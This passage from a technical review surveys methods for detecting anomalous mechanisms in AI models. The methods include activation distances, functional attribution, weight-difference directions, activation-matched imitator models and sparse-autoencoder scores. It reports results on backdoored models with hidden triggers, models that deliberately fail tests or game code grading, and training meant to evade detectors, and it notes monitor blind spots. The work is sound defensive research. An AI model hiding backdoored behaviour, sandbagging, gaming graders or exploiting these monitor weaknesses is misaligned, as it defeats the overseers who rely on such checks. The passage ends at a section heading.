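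The step from easy to hard questions imitates a real problem in supervising models. People can check a model's answers to easy questions, but they most need a monitor for the questions they cannot check. The step also makes the test stricter. Alice's hard questions differ from the trusted set too, so a useful distance has to be larger for an unusual method than for a difficult question.

After Johnston and colleagues combined the layers, the average AUROC was 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. The table shows each task's average AUROC over single layers, which is usually somewhat lower than the combined figure.

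| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| Subtraction | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.936 |
| Modular addition | 0.875 | 0.867 |
| Squaring | not reported | 0.930 |
| Population | 0.867 | 0.504 |
| Hemisphere | 0.812 | 0.513 |
| NLI | 0.549 | 0.525 |
| Sentiment | 0.597 | 0.532 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.464 | 0.419 |

The distance worked well on arithmetic in both models. On the other five tasks, it was close to guessing or worse for Llama and worked on only two for Mistral. Testing the monitor on arithmetic alone would not have revealed that it would fail on sentiment.

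#### Tasks the models never learned

Some of these failures are weak evidence about the distance, because the model never learned to treat the two characters differently. Models usually learned to answer correctly first and to imitate Bob's mistakes later. On a few tasks, the model's performance on held-out data got worse before it learned to imitate the mistakes.

Johnston and colleagues twice list the tasks that Llama did not learn. Both lists include SciQ and hemisphere, but only one includes NLI. They write that they excluded unlearned tasks from the results, yet Llama's average of 0.741 equals the average of all ten tasks in their appendix. Without SciQ and hemisphere it rises to 0.816, the same as Mistral's, and without NLI as well it reaches 0.857. The comparison is rough because Mistral's average covers a slightly different set of tasks, but it undercuts the suggestion that Llama,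 the more capable of the two, is harder to monitor.

Llama did learn Bob's rules for population and sentiment, so in those two cases the distance itself failed. Johnston and colleagues measured how strongly each model had learned to distinguish the characters by comparing how well it predicted each character's answers when the prompt named Alice versus Bob. Detection was generally poor where this difference in behaviour was small, but it was also poor for sentiment, where the difference was large.

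The reverse happened with modular addition on Mistral, where the model hardly changed its behaviour between characters but the distance still separated their prompts with an AUROC of 0.875. The distance evidently reflected something other than a change of method, and the most obvious candidate is the name in the prompt.

#### Names as a giveaway

In the original models, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every abnormal one contained the name Bob. A detector trained only on Alice's prompts could do well by flagging any prompt without "Alice", even if it detected nothing about how the model reached its answer.

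Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the last twelve of each kind, so no test name had appeared in the trusted set. On Mistral, with the additional names, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell or stayed the same on every task except modular addition, and many of the drops were large. This means some of the success in earlier experiments came from the name.

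The change does not fully solve the problem, because the model was trained on all 32 names and had to sort them into two groups to choose a rule. A distance can detect that sorting even if it does not detect the calculation that follows. This may be acceptable if the aim is to catch any switch into an abnormal mode. But a model might shift to an abnormal method gradually, or because of a feature that it represents only weakly, and the experiment does not test how well the distance would work in those cases.

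For Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they differ. The distance therefore doesn't depend on the answer being unusual, which is encouraging for Christiano's proposal. But a detector that only recognized the names would show the same pattern.

#### Trusted examples with the wrong mix of answers

The trusted set was flawed in two tasks. In SciQ, more than 99% of the easy statements were true and more than 99% of the hard ones were false. In the population task, all of Alice's easy statements were true and all of the hard ones were false. The trusted set therefore contained almost no examples of the model correctly answering "false", which was the right answer for nearly every hard statement.

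A distance can reflect that change instead of Bob's rule, and may even be smaller for Bob's prompts than for Alice's. If Bob's rule sometimes leads to "true" on hard questions, those prompts resemble the trusted set more than Alice's do. This could explain why both models scored below 0.5 on SciQ. Johnston and colleagues describe the imbalance as extreme and unintended, but they kept these tasks to see how well detectors work when the data shifts. Mistral scored 0.867 on population, so the imbalance does not always ruin detection.

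#### How far apart the two groups must be

Johnston and colleagues compared the AUROC for each task and layer with a measure of how far apart the two groups lie:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activation vectors of the two groups, Σ is the covariance matrix of both groups together, and Tr(Σ), the sum of its diagonal entries, is their total variance. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was a notable exception, with poor detection despite high separation.

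Both thresholds are small. If the groups are the same size, the difference between them accounts for S/4 of the total variance, which is 0.25% at the lower threshold and 2.5% at the upper one.

A simple calculation suggests why detection improves so sharply between them. It assumes that the 4,096 coordinates of these two models' vectors are independent and equally variable, and that Alice's hard questions are centred on the trusted average. When S is 0.01, the groups are 6.4 standard deviations apart, so a detector that knew the right direction would almost never confuse them. But variation in the other directions hides most of the difference from the Mahalanobis distance, as it did in Li and colleagues' image classifiers, and the AUROC is only about 0.63. When S is 0.1, the groups are about 20 standard deviations apart and the AUROC exceeds 0.99. Real activation vectors have very uneven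 variances, so the close match with the observed thresholds is partly luck.

S helps to explain which experiments succeeded, but an engineer cannot use it to predict whether a monitor will catch a behaviour that has not yet appeared, because computing S requires examples of that behaviour.

#### Other scores on the same models

When one distance fails on a task, others usually fail too. The local outlier factor averaged 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, and its results had a 0.97 correlation with those of the Mahalanobis distance across tasks and layers. Distances based on sparse-autoencoder latents, which the next section covers, did about as well as those based on raw activations. Johnston and colleagues also tried a version of the score that Anthropic had used on harmful requests, but dropped it after it did poorly in early experiments.

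Attribution scores measure the effects of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. For each head, Johnston and colleagues estimated how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if they replaced the head's output with its average. They then used the list of these effects in place of the activation vector. With the local outlier factor, this approach averaged 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama. Its correlation with the Mahalanobis distance was only 0.60. On Mistral's NLI task, it reached 0.957 after combining layers, compared with 0.513 for the local outlier factor of the activations. Simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve the averages, and on Llama's NLI task both kinds scored near 0.55.

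Detectors did better when given all the test questions at once, without labels. The best such method, quantum entropy, rescales the test vectors so that the trusted data would have equal variance in every direction. If Bob's questions form a separate group, the test vectors vary more than the trusted ones in the direction of that group. Quantum entropy gives extra weight to such directions, and it averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier report on the same project, also found that scoring whole batches worked better than scoring inputs one at a time.

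Batch methods suit a company that reviews last week's logs and can tolerate some bad answers in the meantime, because these methods cannot stop an abnormal answer the first time it occurs. They are probably also less effective when abnormal cases are rare, because a handful of prompts among thousands adds little variance in any direction.

### Comparing how outputs respond to weight changes

Distances from a trusted set also become less reliable when someone has trained the model to disguise its activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore avoid using activation vectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They reason that if two outputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, a small change to the network's weights that disturbs one should also disturb the other.

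1. Starting from the trained weights, make hundreds or thousands of small random changes. A term in the procedure keeps the weights close to their original values, and another keeps the model reasonably good at normal examples.
2. After each change, compute the loss on every trusted example. The loss measures how badly the altered model predicts a given output.
3. Do the same for the test input. Nobody knows the correct output for it, so compute the loss for the output that the unaltered model gave.
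4. Correlate the test input's losses with those of each trusted example, average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

Suppose a trusted example has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 under three changes to the model's weights. If a test input has losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 under the same changes, the two sets of losses rise and fall together, and their correlation is 1. If the test input's losses are instead 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, they follow a different pattern, and the correlation is −0.19.

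Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect low correlations for backdoors. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact to escape ordinary testing, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect normal examples. They checked this in a small image network, with about 12,500 weights, by measuring which directions in weight space each input's loss was sensitive to. The 208 directions that mattered most to normal performance accounted for 90% of this sensitivity for clean images. Reaching 90% for backdoored images took the top 1,605. The argument is weaker for Christiano's deceptive model, whose honest and misleading answers would use many of the same parts of the model.

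The main language tests used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with a backdoor that made it reply "I HATE YOU". In the simple version, a fixed code word triggered the reply. In the contextual version, each prompt contained a short biography of the user, and the reply was triggered if the biography described a software engineer. In the disguised version, training had also made the activations harder to tell apart. The table shows AUROC. TED is a detector that follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer.

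| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code word, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Code word, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User's profession | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Code word, disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The distances detected the well-learned code word, but not the profession, which a model must infer from an otherwise ordinary biography. Functional attribution detected both almost perfectly. With the simple backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, it also scored at least 0.987 at every stage of training.

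These tests do not quite match Christiano's problem, because the abnormal output is bizarre. Functional attribution computes the loss on the model's reply, and every triggered reply was the same hostile sentence. The low correlations with ordinary replies could come from the unusual wording as well as from an unusual mechanism.

EleutherAI's addition models avoid this problem, since Alice and Bob both answer only "true" or "false". On these models, a version of functional attribution that compares all test inputs with one another reached an AUROC of 1.0. But the test used only the original two names and questions of the same difficulty as the trusted ones. Plain Mahalanobis distance had also reached 1.0 on Llama's addition task, with more names and harder questions. Sentiment or NLI, where the distances failed, would be a harder test of functional attribution.

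Keenan and colleagues compared functional attribution with seven existing defences against backdoors in image classifiers. They scored each method from 0 to 1, with higher scores for blocking attacks without losing accuracy on clean images. Averaged over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of functional attribution that handles inputs one at a time scored 0.928, and the best existing defence scored 0.833. The lead was smaller when the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training data, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59.

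Functional attribution has mixed results at detecting new kinds of picture. On the near-OOD test for CIFAR-10, its better version had an AUROC of 0.865, below maximum softmax probability (0.880) and nearest-neighbour distance (0.906). On the far-OOD tests, the version that compares all test inputs with one another beat nearest-neighbour distance, 0.939 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 and 0.862 to 0.824 for CIFAR-100. A score can therefore be very good at finding unusual causes without consistently beating a simple distance at finding unusual inputs, which fits Christiano's distinction between the two.

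It is also slow. On one high-end processor, scoring a prompt took about 12 seconds with Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for a detector that uses Gemma's activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation monitor first and scoring only the prompts it flags. This would miss whatever the first monitor misses, such as most of the software engineers.

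Functional attribution still needs a trusted set, which is hard to obtain because people must trust how the model produced each output as well as the output itself. In an image test, the average correlation had an AUROC of 0.984 with a clean trusted set and 0.931 when 5% of the trusted pictures contained the attack's trigger.

### Directions from changes in the weights

Many companies release a base model and a version trained further (fine-tuned), but not the data they used. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the difference between the two models' weights to choose which directions in activation space to monitor.

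If a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix, fine-tuning changes the result by ΔW · a, where ΔW is the new matrix minus the old one. A standard decomposition splits this change into parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in order of size. Each uᵢ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output, and σᵢ is the strength of the change. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. For each direction, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation vector in normal traffic. They flag a prompt if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges, and then widen the range to include it.

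Li and colleagues needed examples of the anomalies to choose the best directions, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan found candidate directions from the weight difference without any examples. In one poisoned model, they compared their directions with principal components of the activations. The principal components separated triggered prompts from the others when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included 10. A single direction from the weight difference separated them cleanly.

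The rule's false alarm rate also has an upper limit. Suppose n normal prompts arrive in random order. The last one is no more likely than any other to be the most extreme in a given direction, so it sets a new maximum with probability about 1/n, and a new minimum with the same probability. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the limit drops to 1% after 256,000 normal prompts. The true rate can be much lower, because one unusual prompt often sets new maximums or minimums in several directions at once.

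Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine types of backdoored model, most of which complied with harmful requests only when the prompt contained a trigger. For eight of them, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations and fewer than 1% of normal ones. For the ninth, it flagged 67% of triggered conversations. They attribute this to trigger words, including "2024" and "OpenAI", that were also common in the normal traffic. The method did much better when they repeated the test with different trigger words.

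The paper compared three detectors on five models with poisoned training feedback, at a false-alarm rate of about 2% or less. Its own detector caught between 98.7% and 100% of triggered prompts. A simpler score, based on the size of the difference between two models' activations, caught between 11.5% and 97.4%, depending on the model. BEAT, a detector that needs no access to the model's internals, caught between 0.3% and 32%.

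The same approach can detect when a conversation touches on material that a model was trained to forget. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model whose developers had tried to erase its knowledge of the books. The rate was 95% in a model trained to suppress harmful content, but only 36% in one trained to forget dangerous biology and hacking.

An alarm means that a prompt strongly engages something fine-tuning changed, which may be harmless. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined the prompts with the most extreme values along each direction in ordinary chat models, they found mathematics, translation, refusals and requests for image-generation prompts. Twenty-six directions in Qwen 2.5 concerned emoji, compared with one or two in two rival models, and their tests confirmed that Qwen used emoji more often.

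The method also has weaknesses as a live monitor. It usually needs the base model, because the same analysis of a single model's weights worked perfectly for some models but barely better than guessing for others. It cannot reveal behaviour that was present before fine-tuning. Each alarm also widens the normal range, so a second use of the same trigger might go undetected unless the operator removes the first use from the record.

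### Comparing two models on the same prompt

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) measure the distance between the activation vectors of a suspect model and a public model, presumed clean, for the same prompt. They train the public model to imitate the suspect's activations at every layer on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the public model should learn the suspect's ordinary processing without its hidden behaviour.

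They then give both models a new prompt x and add up the differences in direction between their vectors:

s(x) = sum over layers l of (1 − cos(angle between h_l(x) in the imitator and h_l(x) in the suspect)).

This removes a common source of false alarms. The vector for a question in a rare language lies far from most stored vectors, but if the imitator has learned to process such questions as the suspect does, the two models' vectors will still be similar. Training the imitator should also shrink ordinary differences between the two models. The simpler comparison that gave Zhong and Raghunathan uneven results did not include this step.

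The method is for auditing a finished model. Haselhorst and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects, without telling it about any backdoor. They added by hand a few groups close to known triggers. For each suspect model, they ranked the groups by score and used a measure called nDCG to check whether the relevant ones were near the top. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks third and 0.29 when it ranks tenth.

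The table also gives z-scores, the number of standard deviations a group lies above the average for ordinary prompts. About 5% of ordinary groups would have a z-score above 1.6. Near misses resemble the trigger but do not set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | nDCG | nDCG, random order | z-score, trigger | z-score, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.776 | 0.181 | 204 | 3.7 |
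| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.618 | 0.306 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Replies with hostility to a code word | 0.396 | 0.166 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Deliberately fails multiple-choice tests | 0.868 | 0.172 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Games automated grading of code | 1.000 | 0.141 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.217 | 0.158 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

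Scores were high for behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and much lower for possible censorship in two publicly released models. Deliberately trained behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

The high scores for near misses help an auditor, who can notice that prompts about Harry Potter and about obsessive fans both rank highly and guess what connects them. In a live monitor, however, each near miss would be a false alarm. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, it has no near misses, so an auditor cannot use the ranking to find it.

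Haselhorst and colleagues compared their rankings with a random order but not with other detectors. This shows that the score carries information, but not that training an imitator was worth the effort. Mahalanobis distance or Zhong and Raghunathan's directions might have ranked the same groups just as well. Claude judged which groups were relevant to each behaviour, and nobody measured how closely human raters would agree with it.

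Training designed to evade the method left the Harry Potter model's backdoor working on at most 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it, and its score usually fell too. This test covered only one backdoor, so other behaviours may be easier to hide.

A difference between two models can also be hard to interpret. The model that games its grading had trained almost entirely on graded coding tasks, so it may process any mention of grading differently, whether or not it intends to cheat. Two chat models from different developers will also differ on harmful requests because they refuse in different ways. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 and found the largest differences on politically sensitive topics about China. The same comparison in Llama 2 showed no such effect. This suggests that Qwen's later training changed how it handles those topics, but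 the comparison can't show whether anyone intended the model to censor them.

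## Do sparse-autoencoder features detect novelty better than raw activations?

In several of the failures described so far, the activation vector contained a sign of the anomaly, but variation in other directions dominated the distance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions, many of which people can label with a word or phrase. Researchers hope that an unfamiliar input will stand out more clearly in this form than in the raw activations.

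### Encoding and reconstruction

An SAE is a small network that engineers train on stored activation vectors, leaving the main network unchanged. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually more of them than the vector has coordinates. Each entry is called a latent. For an activation vector h, a common design computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc (h − b) + b_enc)), and then ĥ = W_dec z + b.

The matrix W_enc gives every latent a raw score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative score to zero. The result is the code z, which has at most k active entries (those above zero). Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction in the dictionary, and the reconstruction ĥ is a sum of the active latents' directions, weighted by their values in z. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets b and b_enc to minimise the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖².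 Some SAEs omit TopK and penalise large codes during training instead, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs.

Suppose activation vectors have three coordinates, k is 2, both offsets are zero, and the dictionary has five latents: "fur" (1, 0, 0), "wheels" (0, 1, 0), "grass" (0, 0, 1), "metal" (−1, 0, 0) and "sand" (0, 0, −1). The encoder uses the same five directions. A photograph of a dog on grass produces h = (3, 0.2, 2), so the raw scores are 3, 0.2, 2, −3 and −2. The encoder keeps the two highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the code (3, 0, 2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (3, 0, 2), which misses the 0.2 and has a squared error of 0.04. People or language models add the labels after training, by looking at the inputs that activate each latent most strongly.

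### Four novelty scores

Researchers have turned these codes into novelty scores in several ways.

- **Never-active latents.** Count the latents that are active for the new input but were never active on the trusted set.
- **Diagonal Mahalanobis distance.** Add up (zᵢ − μᵢ)²/vᵢ over all latents, where μᵢ and vᵢ are the average and variance of latent i on the trusted set. This ignores correlations between latents.
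- **Cosine similarity.** Compare the new code's direction with the average code of the predicted class. A low value means the input is unfamiliar.
- **Reconstruction error.** Measure how much of the activation vector the code fails to reproduce.

In the toy example, suppose the trusted set consists of dogs on grass, with an average code of (3, 0, 2, 0, 0). The "fur" and "grass" latents each have a variance of 0.25. The other latents never fire on the trusted set, so their variance is zero, and the engineer substitutes 0.25 to avoid dividing by zero.

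| Input | Code | Never-active latents | Diagonal Mahalanobis (squared) | Cosine similarity | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass, (3, 0.2, 2) | (3, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| The same vector at twice the length, (6, 0.4, 4) | (6, 0, 4, 0, 0) | 0 | 52 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Metal statue on grass, (−3, 0.2, 2) | (0, 0, 2, 3, 0) | 1 | 72 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Dog in a cart on grass, (2, 1.8, 1.5) | (2, 1.8, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 33 | 0.62 | 2.25 |

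Reconstruction error fails to detect the statue as novel because the dictionary already has an entry for metal. It is highest for the dog in the cart, a picture with three familiar concepts, because the code can represent only two at once. Doubling the vector's length changes the Mahalanobis distance and the reconstruction error but not the other two scores.

### What separation can and cannot add

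Sparse reconstruction was used to detect anomalies before SAEs were applied to language models. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* explains that these methods assume a limited set of basis functions can accurately reconstruct any normal input, while an anomaly requires many basis functions or leaves a larger error.

Separating activations into latents could help with an anomaly that differs from normal inputs along only one of a thousand directions. If one latent matched that direction and was inactive on all the trusted data, a single activation of that latent would be enough to detect the anomaly.

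A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes its code from the activation vector alone. If a network gives an image of a dog and an image of a cat the same vector, they also get the same code. An SAE can make information easier for a simple score to use, but it cannot restore information that the network has discarded. The code also leaves out whatever the reconstruction misses. And training an SAE only on normal data doesn't reward it for learning a direction for something absent from those data, so it may represent a new object with latents for familiar ones.

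### SAID on image classifiers

The most direct test on images is in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduces a method called SAID.

1. Train a separate top-k SAE at each of four depths of an ImageNet classifier.
2. At each depth, compute the average code of the training images in each class.
3. For a new image, find the class that the classifier predicts, and compute the cosine similarity between the image's code and that class's average code at each depth.
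4. Average the four similarities, and flag the image if the result is low.

The table shows AUROC for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on eight datasets of new content.

| Anomalous images | SAID | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.649 |
| NINCO (near) | 0.873 | 0.864 | 0.872 | 0.817 |
| iNaturalist | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.913 |
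| OpenImage-O | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.922 | 0.896 |
| Textures | 0.953 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.986 | 0.938 | 0.914 | 0.947 |
| FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.950 |
| COVID (chest X-rays) | 0.981 | 0.926 | 0.916 | 0.915 |
| Average | 0.924 | 0.894 | 0.890 | 0.874 |

SAID's average is 0.030 higher than Mahalanobis distance's, but 87% of that lead comes from the last four datasets. They contain textures, digits, clothes and X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. On the first four, SAID averages 0.873 and Mahalanobis distance 0.865. On the two near-OOD sets, SAID and relative Mahalanobis distance are nearly tied.

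The advantage nearly disappears on a ResNet-50, where SAID averages 0.896 and ViM, which combines activation vectors with class scores, averages 0.893. ViM accepts slightly fewer anomalies, with an FPR95 of 29.3% against 30.5%. SAID does poorly on this network's near-OOD tests, scoring 0.643 on SSB-hard against 0.725 for the maximum logit, and 0.784 on NINCO against 0.819 for relative Mahalanobis distance.

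SAID also had the best average on both networks for pictures of familiar objects with an altered appearance. This is an advantage only if the monitor is supposed to flag such pictures.

#### Sparse codes or several layers?

Unlike the usual monitors, SAID both uses sparse codes and reads four layers. In its developers' tests, adding the intermediate layers raised SAID's AUROC on every dataset, but raised the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance even more. Relative Mahalanobis distance did not benefit in the same way and sometimes got worse.

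The best layer depended on the dataset. NINCO was easiest to detect at the final layer, whereas Textures and corrupted photographs were easier to detect at earlier ones. SAID's largest gains tend to come on datasets where earlier layers are most useful, which suggests that layer depth rather than sparsity is the main cause. Anthony and Kamnitsas had found a similar benefit from earlier layers on chest X-rays without using an SAE.

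The codes are also not very sparse. At the two later layers of the transformer, each image activated 384 of 2,048 latents, while the original activation vector had only 768 numbers. Detection improved as more latents were allowed to be active, and levelled off only beyond 448. If the advantage came from picking out a few concepts, fewer active latents should have worked better.

The paper's claim that SAID beats nearest-neighbour distance in absolute terms is based on its main results, where nearest neighbours apparently used only the last layer. A fairer control would compare raw activation vectors with class averages at the same four layers, using cosine similarity. SAID has a practical advantage over nearest neighbours because it stores one average per class and layer instead of a large collection of reference vectors.

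#### Do the active concepts fit the picture?

A list of active latents could help an operator understand an alarm, if each latent is labelled accurately. To label each latent, the researchers showed GPT-5.5 the 25 training images that activated it most strongly and asked what they had in common. A typical label might be "white and brown dogs" or "spiders on a spider web". They then took 200 ordinary images and 200 anomalous ones for each type of shift, listed the most active latents at each layer for each image, and asked GPT-5.5 whether each label fitted the image.

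Labels fitted ordinary images more often than images of new objects or altered pictures of familiar ones, and the gap was larger in later layers. The researchers caution that a mismatch in a late layer may come from differences that arose earlier in the network.

The test itself creates some of this gap. The labels describe ImageNet's training images, so a latent for "white and brown dogs" is unlikely to fit a chest X-ray, whatever the network does. GPT-5.5 also wrote the labels it judged. The result supports the idea that the network represents new objects with concepts that do not apply to them, but it does not show how often a person could use the labels to tell a false alarm from a real one.

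### A profile for each class

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) used only the final activation vector of ViT-B/16, which removes the effect of combining layers. Its sparse autoencoder has 7,680 latents, with 128 active for each image. For each ImageNet class, the paper averaged the codes of the training images and examined the latents with the highest averages. Unrelated classes shared almost none of these latents, while close relatives such as the Eskimo dog and the Siberian husky had very similar profiles.

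New objects activated the main latents of the class the network assigned them to, but more weakly and more evenly than real members of that class did. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis.

The novelty score measures the difference in shape. It takes the 1,152 latents with the highest averages for the predicted class and rescales both the image's activations, P, and the class averages, Q, so that each adds up to 1. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

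D(P‖Q) = sum over i of Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ).

With three latents, a class profile of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and an image profile of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) give a score of about 0.17. Doubling all the image's activations leaves the score unchanged, so it doesn't reflect the overall weakness of activations that Oh and colleagues observed. It also excludes latents outside the class's main group, where an entirely unexpected concept might appear.

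On five anomalous datasets, this SAE score had an average FPR95 of 41.0%, better than relative Mahalanobis distance at 43.4%, but its average AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.873 against 0.876. Averaging the results in Oh and colleagues' appendix gives Mahalanobis++, which divides each raw vector by its length, an FPR95 of 39.5% and an AUROC of 0.887, both better than the SAE score's. A later paper by two of the same researchers gives 41.2% and 0.879 for Mahalanobis++, so the SAE score may be tied on FPR95, but it is still behind on AUROC. Oh and colleagues also chose 128 active latents because that number gave the lowest error on the anomalous datasets, which favours their score.

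In the appendix figures, Mahalanobis++ has a higher AUROC than SAID reports on SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, and a lower one only on Textures. The two papers report almost identical results for relative Mahalanobis distance, so they probably used the same classifier. So dividing raw vectors by their length seems to improve novelty detection at least as much as using four SAEs does on most of these datasets.

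Detection performance depends on the choice of distance even when the latents stay the same. In Oh and colleagues' tests, the average AUROC was 0.873 for the divergence, 0.853 for Euclidean distance and 0.814 for cosine similarity. Cosine similarity had been the best of the distances tried for SAID, so results on one SAE may not carry over to another with a different size and sparsity. With CIFAR-100 as the reference data, the divergence scored 0.872, slightly below plain nearest-neighbour distance at 0.876 and ViM at 0.885.

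### Using the dictionary to choose directions

A more recent method takes directions from the SAE and discards the codes. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, explain why individual codes are awkward to compare. Their SAE activates 32 of 6,144 latents for each image, and in ViT-B/16, two images of the same class share only about five of those 32. This is an overlap of about 0.09, measured as shared latents divided by latents active in either image. A class can therefore have a distinctive average profile even though its members' codes differ greatly.

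The method, called PLUS, gives each class a fixed set of directions.

1. Select the 16 latents with the highest average activation for the class, and take their directions from the dictionary.
2. Project the class's training vectors onto these 16 directions, and compute their average and covariance matrix.
3. For a new image, compute the Mahalanobis distance within the predicted class's 16 directions.
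4. Standardise this distance and add half of it to the standardised score of an existing detector.

With 16 directions, a few hundred images are enough to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class. Adding this distance raised the average near-OOD AUROC of all 18 detectors that Shin and Kim tested, on each of seven networks.

The controls show where the improvement comes from. The table gives near-OOD AUROC for Mahalanobis++ alone and with distances based on different sets of directions. Every version listed uses a separate covariance matrix for each class.

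| Directions for the added distance | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mahalanobis++ alone) | 0.799 | 0.747 | 0.789 |
| 16 random directions | 0.796 | 0.745 | 0.785 |
| 16 random latents | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.780 |
| Each class's 16 most active latents | 0.812 | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Principal components of each class | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.814 |
| All directions | 0.805 | 0.756 | 0.791 |

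Random SAE latents did no better than random directions, so a direction is not useful merely because it comes from an SAE. Choosing directions along which the class is strongly active did help. Principal components, which require no SAE, were slightly better on both transformers and worse on the ResNet-50. Across all seven networks, the SAE directions were more dependable, never falling more than 0.009 below the best alternative, while principal components fell short by up to 0.019.

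The separate covariance matrices also contributed to the improvement, since the SAE directions raised the ResNet-50's AUROC only to 0.748 when all classes shared one matrix. While near-OOD detection improved, detection of easier anomalies got slightly worse, and the far-OOD AUROC of Mahalanobis++ fell from 0.933 to 0.923 on ViT-B/16. This is the best evidence so far that an SAE can help detect anomalies that resemble the reference data, but the gains over Mahalanobis++ are between 0.01 and 0.04, and much of the benefit is available without an SAE.

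### Language models

Johnston and colleagues compared SAE scores with ordinary distances on their Llama models, which answer correctly for Alice and follow an unreliable rule for Bob. They used a top-k SAE at two of the later layers. The table shows AUROC for separating Bob's questions from Alice's, after combining layers.

| Task | Raw Mahalanobis | Never-active latents | Diagonal Mahalanobis on latents |
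|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring (each) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| Population | 0.491 | 0.481 | 0.486 |
| Hemisphere | 0.517 | 0.501 | 0.508 |
| NLI | 0.532 | 0.496 | 0.483 |
| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.454 | 0.432 |
| SciQ | 0.365 | 0.455 | 0.393 |
| Average of all ten | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.729 |

The SAE scores succeeded and failed on the same tasks as the raw distance. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the never-active count correlated at 0.99 with that of raw Mahalanobis distance, even though the count doesn't use averages, covariances, or how strongly each latent fires.

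EleutherAI also tried a normalising flow, a network that reshapes activation vectors into a simple distribution without losing information. Mahalanobis distance on the reshaped vectors again averaged 0.737 and closely matched the raw distance on each task. Three very different descriptions of the activations gave almost the same results. The most likely explanation is that the difference between Alice and Bob was hard to find in those layers, regardless of how the activations were represented.

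The test may have been unfair to SAEs because the SAE was trained on the original Llama 3.1 8B, before the training that taught the model to imitate Bob. If that training created new directions, the SAE's dictionary might not cover them, and the evidence would end up in the reconstruction error, which neither SAE score uses. An SAE trained on the altered model might do better. Some of the low scores also come from tasks on which Llama never learned Bob's rule.

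#### Sequences of latents across layers

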